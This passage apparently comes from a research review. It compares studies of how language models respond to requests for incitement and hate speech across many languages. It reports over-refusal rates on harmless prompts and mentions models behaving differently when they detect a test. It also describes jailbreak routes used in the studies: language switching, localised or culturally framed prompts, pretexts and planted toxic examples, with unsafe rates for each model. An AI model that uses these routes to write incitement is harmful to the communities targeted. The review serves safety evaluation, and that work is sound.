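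Ten models answered every prompt, giving 60,000 responses. GPT-4o then labelled each response as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. The labels therefore describe what the models wrote, although the paper sometimes discusses them as if they described the prompts.

The confusion over whether the labels describe questions or responses matters in the paper's opening example, which asks whether one caste is superior to others. The example was labelled "unsafe" in English and Hindi, and "safe" or "ambiguous" in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri conclude that users could get round safety controls by switching language, which would follow if the models had been judging the question. If the labels describe responses, according to the paper's method, the harmful responses were in English and Hindi, and a user who switched to Odia would have received a safe or ambiguous one.

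| Model | Unsafe | Refusal | Consistency across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 1.0% | 12.4% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.6% | 27.1% | 77% |
| Llama 4 | 5.3% | 12.2% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6% | 22.1% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.7% | 22.7% | 67% |
| Command A | 12.9% | 8.8% | 64% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 20.7% | 16.1% | 75% |
| Command R | 33.5% | 11.2% | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.5% | 35.3% | 58% |
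| Qwen1.5 7B | 49.5% | 16.0% | 64% |

These percentages are shares of all responses, including those to the harmless controls, so they are not unsafe rates in the sense used here. They also count factual errors as well as harm, because the judge's instructions define a factually incorrect response as unsafe, and a weak model makes many such errors. Only 4.6% of Qwen1.5's responses were labelled safe, although a quarter of the prompts were harmless. Even if all of those safe responses were to harmless prompts, more than 80% of its responses to harmless prompts received some other label. Much of its 49.5% is therefore probably due to bad Odia and factual errors.

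The best-known result is that only 12.8% of prompts received the same label in all twelve languages from the same model. The abstract describes this as different judgments in nearly 90% of cases "when the language changes", which is too strong, because a prompt fails the test if even one of its twelve responses gets a different label. If each response independently had an 84.3% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all twelve would get it about 13% of the time (0.843¹² ≈ 0.13). The figure is therefore compatible with models that behave the same way in most languages for most prompts. The consistency scores in the table, which range from 58% to 85%, must come from a looser measure, but the paper does not explain how the two are related.

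The judge's mistakes also lower the agreement. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri checked 400 labelled responses and found that GPT-4o had labelled 33 unsafe ones as safe and 15 harmless ones as unsafe, an error rate of 12%. If such errors were random, a model that behaved identically in every language would get twelve matching labels only about 22% of the time (0.88¹²). This is a rough guide, because the errors probably aren't random and a judge may make the same mistake on a prompt in every language. But it suggests that a good part of the apparent inconsistency comes from errors in measurement.

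Some of the disagreement would not matter even if the judge were perfect, because the judge could label an appropriate refusal either "safe" or "refusal". A model that declined a request in both Tamil and Odia might therefore get two different labels. The researchers also capped responses at 200 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Many models need more tokens to write a sentence in some Indian scripts than in others, so the cap may have cut off more responses in some languages. One published example of an ambiguous response, in Kannada, stops partway.

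The differences between languages fit this suspicion. Hindi and Marathi had the highest shares of safe responses. Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more refusals and more ambiguous responses, and 54% of Qwen1.5's responses in Odia were ambiguous. This pattern shows models handling a language poorly, which is different from writing more hate in it. The published counts leave out English, so they can't be used to compare it with any of the twelve languages.

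#### Religion, caste and politics

Religion, caste and politics are the categories most relevant to communal violence. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that more than 60% of responses in the religious and political categories were either unsafe or refusals. Because this figure combines the two, a model that refused every request for religious hatred would score 100%, and so would a model that fulfilled every one. The researchers treat the heavy refusal on religion and politics as a sign of over-caution, but many of those prompts ask for material that a model should decline to write. Prompts about caste drew a somewhat more even mix of responses.

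One political prompt, which asks how to spread rumours of a rigged election in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, comes close to violent mobilisation content. Llama 3.3's responses in twelve languages were split evenly among the four labels, with three safe, three unsafe, three refusals and three ambiguous. This is the greatest possible disagreement, an entropy of 2 bits. The same user could have received help or a refusal depending on the language. However, this is only one prompt, and the researchers picked it out because it was extreme.

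Over-refusal was a serious problem for a few models, although the average refusal rate for harmless prompts across models was much lower, at roughly 4–9%. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi (77 of 125) and 30.4% in Bengali. Llama 4, a much stronger model, refused 23.2% in Telugu. Qwen1.5 refused most often in Hindi (33.6%), the best-resourced of the twelve languages, which a shortage of training data would not easily explain. The models that over-refuse also give many unsafe responses, so a Punjabi speaker with an ordinary question about a festival may be worse off than one who wants something hateful.

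### Recognising antisemitism in Persian

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, questioned four newer chatbots in Persian and English between 9 and 30 March 2026, during the Iran war. *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian*, which the ADL published on 8 July 2026, reports that all four did better at rejecting antisemitic conspiracy theories and stereotypes in English than in Persian.

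The study tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 with eight questions that an ordinary user might ask after encountering a conspiracy theory, such as whether Americans were dying for Israel. It therefore measures whether a chatbot recognises and rejects an antisemitic premise, not whether it would write a speech urging people to attack Jews.

One question used a derogatory Persian adjective, derived from the word for Jew, to describe American conduct towards Iran. In English, Gemini consistently called the term antisemitic, and in at least one case it declined to answer. In Persian, it mostly discussed national interests and strategy without objecting to the question. Grok firmly rejected an English question about whether Donald Trump was a puppet of the Jews. In Persian, it also answered no, but in one response it said only that he was not a puppet "in the strictest sense"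 of the word, then dwelt on how much influence Israel had over him.

ADL's full report separates this reluctance to name antisemitism from gaps in knowledge. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English responses and none in Persian. Gemini's Persian responses described the war as a future possibility after it had begun. These failures leave Persian speakers with worse information, but they aren't failures of safety training. The adjective is harder to classify, because Persian speakers use it routinely even though they know it is an insult. ADL suspects the models reproduce that usage.

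ADL's report interprets the responses but gives no rates of unsafe ones, and there are reasons to treat it as exploratory. Asking four models eight prompts ten times in each of two languages would produce 640 responses, but ADL reports 800. The researchers read the Persian responses in a machine translation by another Gemini model, and a native speaker reviewed 20 of them. If the translation flattened the tone, the Persian responses would look more hesitant than they were. Still, the examples are consistent, and a flattened tone would not explain why Gemini ignored the slur.

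A model that accepts a conspiracy theory as the basis of a question would plausibly also accept it as the basis of a pamphlet, but nobody has shown this for Persian. A pamphlet request has other features that might trigger a refusal, and the ADL questions had few of them.

### When English is the weaker language

*LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) reports many cases where models were not safest in English, contrary to the worry discussed so far. Its test set, M-ALERT, has about 15,000 prompts in each of English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. The researchers chose the best of several machine translations for each prompt, and human reviewers rated a sample of the translations highly. LlamaGuard 3, a guard model, then labelled each response as safe or unsafe. The prompts fall into 32 narrow categories, so ethnic hatred and propaganda can be examined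 separately. The table gives unsafe rates, calculated from the published safe rates, for five of the ten models that the researchers examined closely.

| Model | Ethnic hatred: English | Ethnic hatred: other four | Propaganda: English | Propaganda: other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.1% | 0–1% | 26% | 15–38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.3% | 0–1% | 23% | 8–32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 0–0.4% | 45% | 2–7% |
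| Command R | 3% | 7–10% | 65% | 49–69% |
| Aya 23 8B | 21% | 22–29% | 49% | 39–58% |

On prompts about ethnic hatred, the unsafe response rates of models from OpenAI, Google and Meta barely differ between languages. Command R's rate is 3% in English but nearly 10% in Spanish. Aya 23, which was built to be multilingual, often writes hateful material in every language, so the differences between languages are a smaller problem than its high rate overall.

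The pattern was quite different for propaganda, where English had the highest unsafe rate for four of the ten models and German for another four. Llama 3.1 produced the requested material 45% of the time in English and 3% in German. This is surprising because developers do most of their safety training in English. Friedrich and colleagues attribute the result to inconsistent safety training across languages.

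The wording of the prompts may be part of the explanation. In the researchers' own example, the prompt asks for a fake news article about Donald Trump. Llama 3.1 refused in German, but in English it wrote a spoof about his love of burgers, which counted as unsafe. An English speaker can easily read "fake news article" as a request for a joke. The German version uses a word closer to "forged", which sounds like a request for help with deception. The researchers checked the translation and considered it accurate, and it is, but the model may still have been responding to a less innocent request in German.

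The 45% can't be taken as the rate for incitement, because a spoof about burgers is very different from incitement. The very low rates for ethnic hatred can't be either. A request for a speech full of slurs resembles the hatred prompts, which these models nearly always handle safely, but a request for a false report that a minority has desecrated a shrine looks more like a request for a fake news article. If models treat it as they treat other invented news, the unsafe rate for rumours could be much higher than the rate for open hatred, in English as well as in other languages. M-ALERT does not test this directly, and results from five well-resourced European languages are weak evidence about Odia or Tigrigna.

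### English compliance with political harms

A model can be equally harmful in two languages, so the level of harm in English matters as well as the gap between languages. *SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 585 English prompts about political abuses, based on the history of 34 countries. It has no category for incitement. The closest categories are propaganda, human rights violations and war crimes, but many of those prompts ask for help that a government might want in repressing people, which is closer to attack planning than to incitement.

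When asked plainly for propaganda, Claude Sonnet 4 produced harmful material 5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 18%, GPT-4o 20%, Llama 3.1 8B 26% and Mistral 7B 59%. The rates were lower for human rights violations, at 0% for Claude, 3% for GPT-4o and 28% for Mistral. The results for war crimes were similar. As in M-ALERT, models that rarely helped with open persecution helped more often with propaganda.

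The paper's abstract gives attack success rates of 97–98% for Mistral, but the highest rate in any category for plain requests was 62.5%, so the larger figures must come from the paper's tests of technical attacks. The combined scores don't match the category scores. Mistral's combined score of 27.7% is lower than its score in every category, which is impossible for an average. Weighting the category scores by number of prompts gives about 43% for Mistral, 11% for GPT-4o and 3% for Claude.

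ADL's *The Safety Divide* provides another English baseline, for 17 downloadable models and two from OpenAI. The downloadable models gave harmful responses to a request for Holocaust denial 14% of the time, and to a request for the addresses of synagogues and nearby gun shops 44% of the time. The researchers reviewed some responses by hand, but they also scored responses by searching for words such as "kill" and "racist", so a response that explains why a claim is racist can count against the model. This may partly explain why GPT-5 scored 26% for harmful content and the older GPT-4o scored 0%. ADL notes that OpenAI designed GPT-5 to give partial, safe answers where GPT-4o would have refused.

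### What developers publish

Developers could settle much of this, since they have access to their newest models first and can afford large tests in many languages, but the results they publish are usually too broad to help. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Anthropic's safety document for a 2025 model, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.8% of requests that broke Anthropic's rules, in tests run only in English.

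Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, and found minimal differences between the languages. This is better evidence about recent models than most outside studies can offer, and it suggests that large gaps between major languages are no longer inevitable. But all seven languages have plenty of text available for training, so the result does not cover those in which earlier researchers found the largest gaps. The result also combines many kinds of harm, which could hide a weakness on incitement in a language such as Hindi. Overall, the model gave harmless responses to about 98% of harmful requests, but it failed more than a quarter of those about illegal drugs.

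Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, also from 2026, responded harmlessly to a high proportion of single harmful requests and refused very few legitimate ones. This summary does not give a rate for incitement in any particular language.

None of the studies below tested Claude Opus 5 or the current leading models from OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI, so they don't show how often any of these models produces incitement in each language. The newest models in the outside studies are the four in ADL's Persian comparison, and all four now have successors. The small pilot of Inspect India Evals doesn't provide these rates either, because it tested only downloadable models.

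| Study | Date | Models | Languages | Harm measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 2025 | 5 for writing, 10 for recognition | Writing: English only. Recognition: English, Amharic, Afaan Oromo, Tigrigna | Hate speech | All 5 wrote it, 2 after reassurance; GPT-4o recognised 86% in English and 8–32% in the Ethiopian languages |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | 2026 | 10 | 12 South Asian languages | Several harms pooled, plus factual error | 1–50% of responses unsafe, depending on the model; same label in all 12 languages for 12.8% of prompts |
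| ADL, Persian study | 2026 | 4 | Persian, English | Failure to reject antisemitic premises | All 4 weaker in Persian; no rates |
| Friedrich and colleagues | 2024 | 10 in detail | English, German, French, Italian, Spanish | Ethnic hatred and propaganda, separately | Little gap on hatred for most leading models; large gaps on propaganda, in both directions |
| Pandey and colleagues | 2025 | 8 | English | Political harms, by category | 5–59% unsafe on propaganda |
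| ADL, *The Safety Divide* | Undated | 19 | English | Antisemitic and dangerous content | 14% harmful on Holocaust denial among downloadable models |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | English | All harms pooled | 98.8% harmless |
| Anyanwu and colleagues | 2026 | 6 | English, Yoruba, Nigerian Pidgin | Four harms pooled | Highest unsafe rate in Pidgin; lowest in Yoruba, where models often misunderstood |

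## Whether the language or the local context makes the difference

Many of the tests described so far used requests translated from English. Translation doesn't change the setting, so a prompt about a mayor in Ohio is still about a mayor in Ohio when it is translated into Hindi. Someone who wanted to set neighbours against each other in a particular town would name the town and the minority, mention the killing that people there still argue about, and use the word the majority uses for the minority in private. Researchers call it localisation when a request is rewritten with different groups, places and grievances but the same purpose, and transcreation when the language changes too.

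When a model fails to refuse a request for incitement, the fix depends on the cause. If the model failed because of the language, developers need safety training in more languages. If it failed because of the local content, translating the training set won't help much, and the same request in English may succeed just as easily.

### Four versions of the same request

To separate the two effects, researchers need every request in four versions. The unsafe rates in this table are invented.

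| | American setting | Local setting |
|---|---|---|
| English | 10% | 18% |
| Local language | 16% | 36% |

Changing only the language adds 6 percentage points in the American setting and 18 in the local one, for an average language effect of 12 points. Changing only the setting adds 8 points in English and 20 in the local language, for an average context effect of 14. If the two effects were additive, the rate for the local language in the local setting would be 10 + 6 + 8 = 24%. It is actually 36%, and the extra 12 points are the interaction effect. Here, the local setting raises the rate more in the local language than in English.

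Researchers who only translate would find the 6-point gap and might conclude that the model is nearly as safe in the local language as in English. If they instead compared the first cell with the last, they would find a 26-point gap, and their readers would probably attribute all of it to the language.

Even with all four cells, localisation is harder to get right than translation, because a localised request may be more dangerous than the original. For example, the original request might be for a leaflet against immigrants, while the local version names a community that a mob attacked last month. The second request calls for more caution, so equal rates of unsafe responses would not show that the model handles both equally well.

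### Korean and English

Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) made the full comparison for English and Korean in *ROK-FORTRESS*. They work at Scale AI, an American company, and the Korea AI Safety Institute. Of their 1,235 harmful prompts, 670 refer to particular places, people or institutions, and each of these prompts exists in all four versions. Native Korean speakers replaced the American references with comparable Korean ones, for example swapping an American military test site for a Korean one. The remaining 565 prompts have no local references and exist only in English and Korean.

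The study reports a risk score instead of an unsafe rate. Each prompt has a checklist of up to seven harmful things a response might contain, weighted from 1 to 3 by severity. Three judge models vote on whether a response contains each item. A refusal scores 0. If a checklist has three items weighted 1, 2 and 3, a response that contains only the item weighted 3 scores 3 ÷ 6, or 50 out of 100.

Lee and colleagues found that Korean settings were less effective than American ones at getting past safeguards, though they had expected the reverse because the safeguards were built around American settings. Across 14 models, the score was about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, and about 4 points lower for Korean settings than for American ones. With English prompts, all 14 models had lower scores for the Korean settings. For most models, the effects of language and setting roughly added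 together. The interaction between them remained significant after correction for testing 14 models only in K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, both Korean. Their scores fell 7 to 8 points less from English to Korean when the prompt was also set in Korea.

The averages don't show that the safer language varied from case to case. In 1,048 cases the same model gave a safe response in one language and an unsafe one in the other, and in about a third of these the unsafe response was in Korean. Changing the setting also made some responses safer and others less safe. Claude Opus 4.5 answered a question about getting an untraceable gun in Dallas but refused the same question about Incheon. Llama 4 Maverick refused to plan a smuggling route from Mexico to the United States but planned one from China to Korea.

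Part of the Korean advantage comes from how the researchers made the prompts. Red-teamers had added pretexts to many of the requests and refined them in English against American models, and those refinements may work less well in translation. To check, Lee and colleagues reduced every prompt to a plain request of one or two sentences and counted how often the models complied. The average advantage of Korean fell from 10 points to 0.9. It remained 4.5 points for the five closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but five open-weight models from outside Korea complied 6 points more often in Korean. The two experiments use different measures, so their averages aren't strictly comparable, but that doesn't easily explain the reversal in the open-weight models.

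The models also refused more harmless requests in Korean, in some cases about twice as many, so some of the apparent safety is general caution. Caution doesn't explain all of it, because for 12 of the 14 models the responses that weren't refusals were also less harmful in Korean. The judges were less reliable in Korean, where their scores had a correlation of 0.75 with human scores on translated prompts, compared with 0.86 on the English originals. A human check on 97 tasks found a difference in the same direction for all five models it covered, and the difference was statistically significant for two.

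For political violence, the language effect was 11 points and the context effect 5, close to the overall figures. These results come closest to separating language from context for a harm related to incitement, but the relation is distant. Only 100 of the 370 prompts in that category concern disinformation and riots; the rest are about terrorism and illegal weapons. The seven types of checklist item, such as acquiring a weapon, choosing a target or timing an attack, also suit attack planning well, but a rousing speech against a minority could contain almost none of them and still be very dangerous.

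Lee and colleagues also reran MultiJail, an older test that only translates its prompts, on 13 models. The average unsafe rate was 22% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese and 25% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost no gap, but Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe rate was 17 percentage points higher in the second group. Translation alone no longer makes the stronger models much less safe, so it is more important to find out how local content affects them.

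### Swapped names and new grievances

Other researchers have found that local content raises the unsafe rate. Lee and colleagues cite two such results for Korean, from the benchmarks CAGE and KSAFE-MM. They suggest that the results differ because the teams localised different things. *ROK-FORTRESS* keeps the plot of each request and swaps the names, while KSAFE-MM also adds images and new requests about sensitive subjects in Korean history and society. Incitement is closer to the new requests in KSAFE-MM because it draws on local hostilities, which replacing an American agency with a Korean one doesn't introduce.

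*TukaBench* (2026), a test for African languages, supports the same conclusion as two Korean benchmarks. Prompts grounded in local culture drew more harmful responses and more deflections (the benchmark's term for misunderstood requests and off-target responses) than prompts translated directly from English. Switching from English to an African language mostly increased deflections, and its effect on harmful responses varied by model.

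A more controlled experiment suggests that local details can change which requests get past a model without much changing how many do. *How I Aligned Your Model* tested two models in twelve languages, filling the gaps in fixed request templates with either generic or locally authentic details. The unsafe rate was 13–14% with local details and about the same with generic ones. But of the requests that got past a model in either version, only 40–45% did so in both. Of the failures that occurred in just one version, nearly half occurred only with local details. A developer who fixed every failure found by a translated test would still miss many others, and the overall rate would not reveal them.

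### Four African languages, with a cell missing

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) compared literal and localised prompts in Hausa, Amharic, Swahili and Twi. Native speakers corrected machine translations of a set of harmful English questions, then reworded them to sound natural and local. The researchers examined the internal workings of three small open-weight models, from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, rather than scoring their responses.

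A model represents each prompt as a long list of numbers at every stage of its processing. Oppong and colleagues averaged these lists over harmful English prompts, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference as the direction in which harmfulness moves the model's internal state. Earlier research links this direction to refusal. They calculated the same difference in each African language and asked how much of the English movement reappeared:

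*retained share = (English difference · other difference) ÷ (English difference · English difference) × 100%*

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A share of 100% would mean harmful prompts in Hausa push the model as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts do, and a negative share means they push it the other way. In each cell below, the first figure is for literal prompts and the second is for localised ones.

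| Model | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.6% / −3.7% | −7.4% / −7.6% | 27.3% / 27.7% |
| Mistral 7B | −0.6% / −2.9% | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.0% / −2.2% | −1.2% / 0.5% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

Switching from English to an African language removes nearly all of the signal, except for Swahili in Llama. Localising the prompt then shifts the signal by about three points at most. On this evidence, language matters far more than context, but the localisation was very light. In one published Swahili example, the literal and localised versions of a question about a fake bank account differ only in the word used for "fake". In a Hausa example, the rewording changed a question about Native Americans into one about people from India born in America. Neither change adds a local grievance or slur, so the comparison is mostly between stiff and natural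 wording.

The Hausa, Amharic and Swahili prompts also have no localised English version, so nobody can calculate the context effect in English or the interaction between language and context. The harmless prompts in these languages came from different collections from the harmful ones, so the difference between them may partly reflect topic and style. The models also often failed to understand the prompts, and Qwen answered one Amharic prompt in Chinese.

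The paper's other measure is the probability that a model opens with one of a list of standard refusal phrases. It averaged 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones, a difference too small to need explaining. Such lists miss refusals that are worded differently, so Oppong and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the models fail to begin a refusal in almost 99% of cases. It's also hard to tell how low 1% is without the same figure for English prompts.

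### Why LSR cannot isolate language

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused harmful prompts less often in West African languages than in English. He gave the model 14 prompts per language in January 2026. It refused about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with around two million speakers.

The English prompts, however, ask for the harmful information outright, while the matching prompts in the other languages place it in a culturally familiar frame, such as a traditional ruler's court, a folklore collection or a historical drama. Because both the language and the frame change, this is like comparing the 10% cell with the 36% cell in the invented table above. Some of the fall in refusals may be due to the frame, which would probably have weakened refusals in English as well. Faruna argues that language is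 the dominant factor and that English refusals stay high even with a cultural frame, but he doesn't publish the rates needed to separate the two effects, those for framed English prompts and blunt Yoruba prompts.

The scoring biases the results in the same direction as the framing. A program searched the responses for English refusal phrases, so it would have missed a full-length refusal in Igbo, as Faruna acknowledges. He also proposes an index for the share of English refusals lost in another language, which is one minus the ratio of that language's refusal rate to the English rate. For Igala, where the rates are 35% and 90%, the index should be 0.61, but he reports 0.55, which is the difference between the two rates. The ranking of the four languages shouldn't be relied on much either, because each was tested with only 14 prompts. The prompts concern killing, poisons and targeted violence,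 so even a reliable result would have been about attack planning rather than incitement.

### Dehumanising words in conflict zones

In many places, the most dangerous part of a text is a word that means little to outsiders. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) defines coded language as ambiguous wording that appears neutral but carries a hateful meaning. One example is Abdul, an ordinary first name that people on some extremist forums use as a slur for Muslims. A list of banned words can't solve this problem, because the same word is harmless nearly everywhere else.

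Kryshtal (2026) tested models on terms of this sort as part of a wider study, *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* The study borrows a standard from aid work called conflict sensitivity, under which an organisation checks whether its actions will deepen divisions between groups. A model fails if, for instance, it treats the denial of a documented genocide as one view among others or leaves a dehumanising term unchallenged. The study measures how a model talks about a conflict, but not whether it would write incitement on request.

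Claude Opus 4 wrote 15 base scenarios drawn from real conflicts, including those in eastern Congo, Ukraine, Myanmar, South Sudan and the Balkans, and a peacebuilding practitioner reviewed them. Each scenario also had five variations, which makes 90 conversations per model:

- the user presses for "balance" or says the question is purely academic;
- the user claims a profession, such as journalist or aid worker;
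- the scenario moves to another region;
- it moves to another period, during or after the conflict;
- the user's messages contain slurs or coded terms.

An automated user held a three-turn conversation with each model and adapted its questions to the responses. Claude Sonnet 4 then scored each conversation from 1 to 10, where 7 or more is a failure. All the conversations were in English, and the results date from April 2026.

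| Model | Failures, standard mode | Failures, with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 20% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | – |
| Grok 3 Mini | – | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | – |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. The effect of extended reasoning is less certain, since even Claude's improvement amounts to about eight conversations out of 90. Pressure for balance increased failures the most, from 13% to 100% for GPT-4o-mini and from 20% to 87% for Grok 4. When a user asked Grok 4 to stop presenting the Srebrenica genocide as established, it moved the legal finding out of the title and listed it as one interpretation. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning failed 7% of the time with or without the pressure.

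The coded terms included *inyenzi*, meaning cockroach, which propagandists in Rwanda used for Tutsi; *kalar*, a slur against the Rohingya in Myanmar; and *balija*, a slur against Bosniaks. The best models failed none of these conversations. Grok 4 failed 60%, presumably nine out of 15, which gives a 95% interval of about 32% to 84%. A model with no failures in 15 could still have a true failure rate as high as 22%.

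Kryshtal describes Grok 4's result as a failure to recognise dehumanising language, but the score can't establish that. In the published Myanmar example, the user writes as an aid worker, calls a community *kalar* and complains that its members now claim to be Rohingya. Grok 4 does not comment on the word and describes Rohingya identity as a point of contention, much as Myanmar's government does. It may have failed to recognise the slur, or it may equally have recognised it and left it uncorrected, which is a different fault and needs a different remedy. Asking each model separately what the word means would have distinguished these explanations.

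The paper gives no separate results for the three terms, so it doesn't show whether models handle *inyenzi* better than *balija*. The regional scores are suggestive, since models did well on Rwanda and its neighbours, while Myanmar was in the worse half for six of the nine configurations. Conversations about Ukraine and about Israel and the Palestinians had the worst average scores. Kryshtal's explanation is that tribunals and historians have written at length about older conflicts, whereas models' information about current ones comes largely from partisan news. If that is right, a slur that began circulating last month would be even harder for models to handle, but no published test includes one.

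The use of automated conversations and scoring limits all of these findings. The automated user asked each model different follow-up questions, so the conversations were not identical. The judge is also one of the models tested. Five runs of the judge on the same transcripts agreed well, with an alpha of 0.81, but this shows only that its scoring is consistent, since it could miss the same slur in every run. Two practitioners scored a sample blind to calibrate the scoring guide, and this validation was still under way when the paper appeared.

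Because every conversation was in English, the study also can't show whether models recognise a term better in the language it comes from. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) varied the language of the prompt and the cultural context separately in a test of whether models detect stereotypes. Models did significantly better with prompts in the local language than in English in four of eight comparisons. But they also detected American stereotypes better when prompted in Dutch than in English, apparently because English prompts tended to produce generic answers.

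### Threats that only a local reader would see

These results raise the possibility that a model would refuse to write an open call to violence but would write a text that only local people would recognize as a threat. Nobody has tested this directly, so the only evidence comes from studies of other questions.

Good evidence suggests that models react more to explicit harm than to harm that depends on local knowledge. In the European-language tests described earlier, leading models almost never wrote openly hateful material about ethnic groups. In the Nigerian tests, Anyanwu and colleagues found that the models refused 52% of requests for harmful instructions in English and in Pidgin, and gave harmful responses to 27%. The models refused few prompts about cultural stereotypes and discrimination in any language, and 44% of their responses in Pidgin were harmful. However, stereotypes are not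 threats and the two categories contain entirely different requests, so the Nigerian results don't compare open and veiled versions of the same thing.

Grok 4's results show that at least one widely used model will continue a conversation around a slur without objecting. The best models in the same study did object, which suggests that developers can teach models this vocabulary. A model unfamiliar with a coded term also won't introduce it, so the threatening language has to come from the user and the model writes only the text around it.

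The Korean results are weak evidence against the idea. Local settings made models more careful on average, but the harm in those prompts was explicit whichever country they named.

Vocabulary is also the easier part of the problem. A call to meet at a bridge, like the one described earlier, can be dangerous speech even if it contains no slur or threat. A model could recognize every slur in the region and still miss the danger because it lacks information about the town's history. That failure would have little to do with the language of the request and would be about as likely in English, unless the local press had covered the earlier killings only in the local language and the model had been trained on that coverage.

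For a proper test, local writers would need to write an open and a veiled version of each request, in both English and the local language. They would also need to write a copy of the veiled version set in a town with no such history. Readers from the area, not a judge model, would then have to label the responses. If a model refused the open versions, complied with the veiled ones and treated the two towns alike, that would confirm the suspicion for that model and that place.

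## How framing and technical attacks change the unsafe rate

A user who gets a refusal can try again with adversarial framing or a technical attack. Adversarial framing presents a harmful request under a pretext, such as fiction, research or claimed authority, without altering the model or encoding the text. A technical attack manipulates the form of the input (such as by encoding the text), the model's context (such as by planting examples in the conversation) or its weights (such as by retraining an open-weight model) to weaken refusals.

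Framing and technical attacks can both raise the unsafe rate in any language. For communal violence, the important question is whether they raise it more in some languages than in others. If they widen the gap between languages, speakers of low-resource languages face most of the added danger. If they push every language up to a similar high rate, safety training in more languages would not be enough to fix the problem.

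### Borderline cases

Millions of people type Hindi in Roman letters and mix in English words on their phones. An attacker might type the same sentence as one of them, hoping that the model's safety training doesn't cover it. Only the purpose makes this a technical attack, and neither the model nor researchers can observe it, so it is sensible to count everyday spelling and language mixing as plain requests. A failure on these requests affects everyone who writes this way. Studies have not settled how much such writing changes model behavior, although *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Yoo and colleagues in which models handled identical content differently when the languages were mixed.

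Earlier studies mostly kept the test setting fixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* also varies the signs that a request is part of a test, because a model that detects a test may behave differently with ordinary users.

Translation raises the same difficulty. A request in Zulu is a plain request when it comes from a Zulu speaker and a technical attack when an English speaker chose Zulu because refusals are weaker in that language, but the model's unsafe rate is the same in both cases.

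A pretext may be true, as when a novelist wants a villain's speech. Some tests combine several changes, as Inspect India Evals did in its three-turn conversations and LSR did in its culturally framed prompts. Planted examples count as a technical attack because they change the model's context, but they need no expertise, since a user might paste in abusive replies from a neighbourhood group and ask for another.

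### How a gap can shrink and grow at once

Suppose researchers send a model 1,000 requests for incitement in English and the same 1,000 in a local language. They send each set plainly, then with a moderate manipulation, then with a strong one. The counts of unsafe responses below are invented.

| | English | Local language | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20 | 120 | 6.0 | 10 points |
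| Moderate manipulation | 600 | 780 | 1.3 | 18 points |
| Strong manipulation | 980 | 995 | 1.02 | 1.5 points |

Moderate manipulation lowers the ratio from 6 to 1.3 but almost doubles the gap in percentage points. The model writes 580 more harmful texts in English and 660 more in the local language. Whether manipulation widens the gap therefore depends on the measure used. For a town where people might circulate the texts, the number of harmful texts matters more than the ratio.

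The last row shows a ceiling effect. An unsafe rate cannot exceed 100%, so when the rates in both languages are close to 100%, they can differ only slightly. The model in the example still refuses four times as often in English (20 refusals against 5), but refusals are so rare in both languages that a test with 100 requests would probably miss the difference.

### Hateful posts in Singapore's languages

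In *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025) compared plain requests with requests preceded by toxic examples. Their dataset, SGToxicGuard, covers Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, with English for comparison. In the task closest to incitement, a model had to rewrite a hateful statement as an engaging social media post with the same message. The number of statements ranged from 1,581 in Malay to 2,563 in English.

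The table gives the share of hateful posts, first for plain requests and then for requests preceded by two examples.

| Model | English | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION | 10% / 14% | 18% / 16% | 23% / 12% | 28% / 4% | 34% / 19% |
| SeaLLM | 9% / 10% | 60% / 67% | 43% / 72% | 39% / 27% | 36% / 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% / 11% | 57% / 69% | 53% / 66% | 50% / 51% | 60% / 60% |
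| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1% / 0.9% | 36% / 45% | 5% / 12% | 9% / 17% | 36% / 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% / 51% | 54% / 77% | 75% / 71% | 70% / 60% | 57% / 63% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 2% / 3% | 32% / 0.4% | 15% / 0% | 16% / 31% | 45% / 43% |

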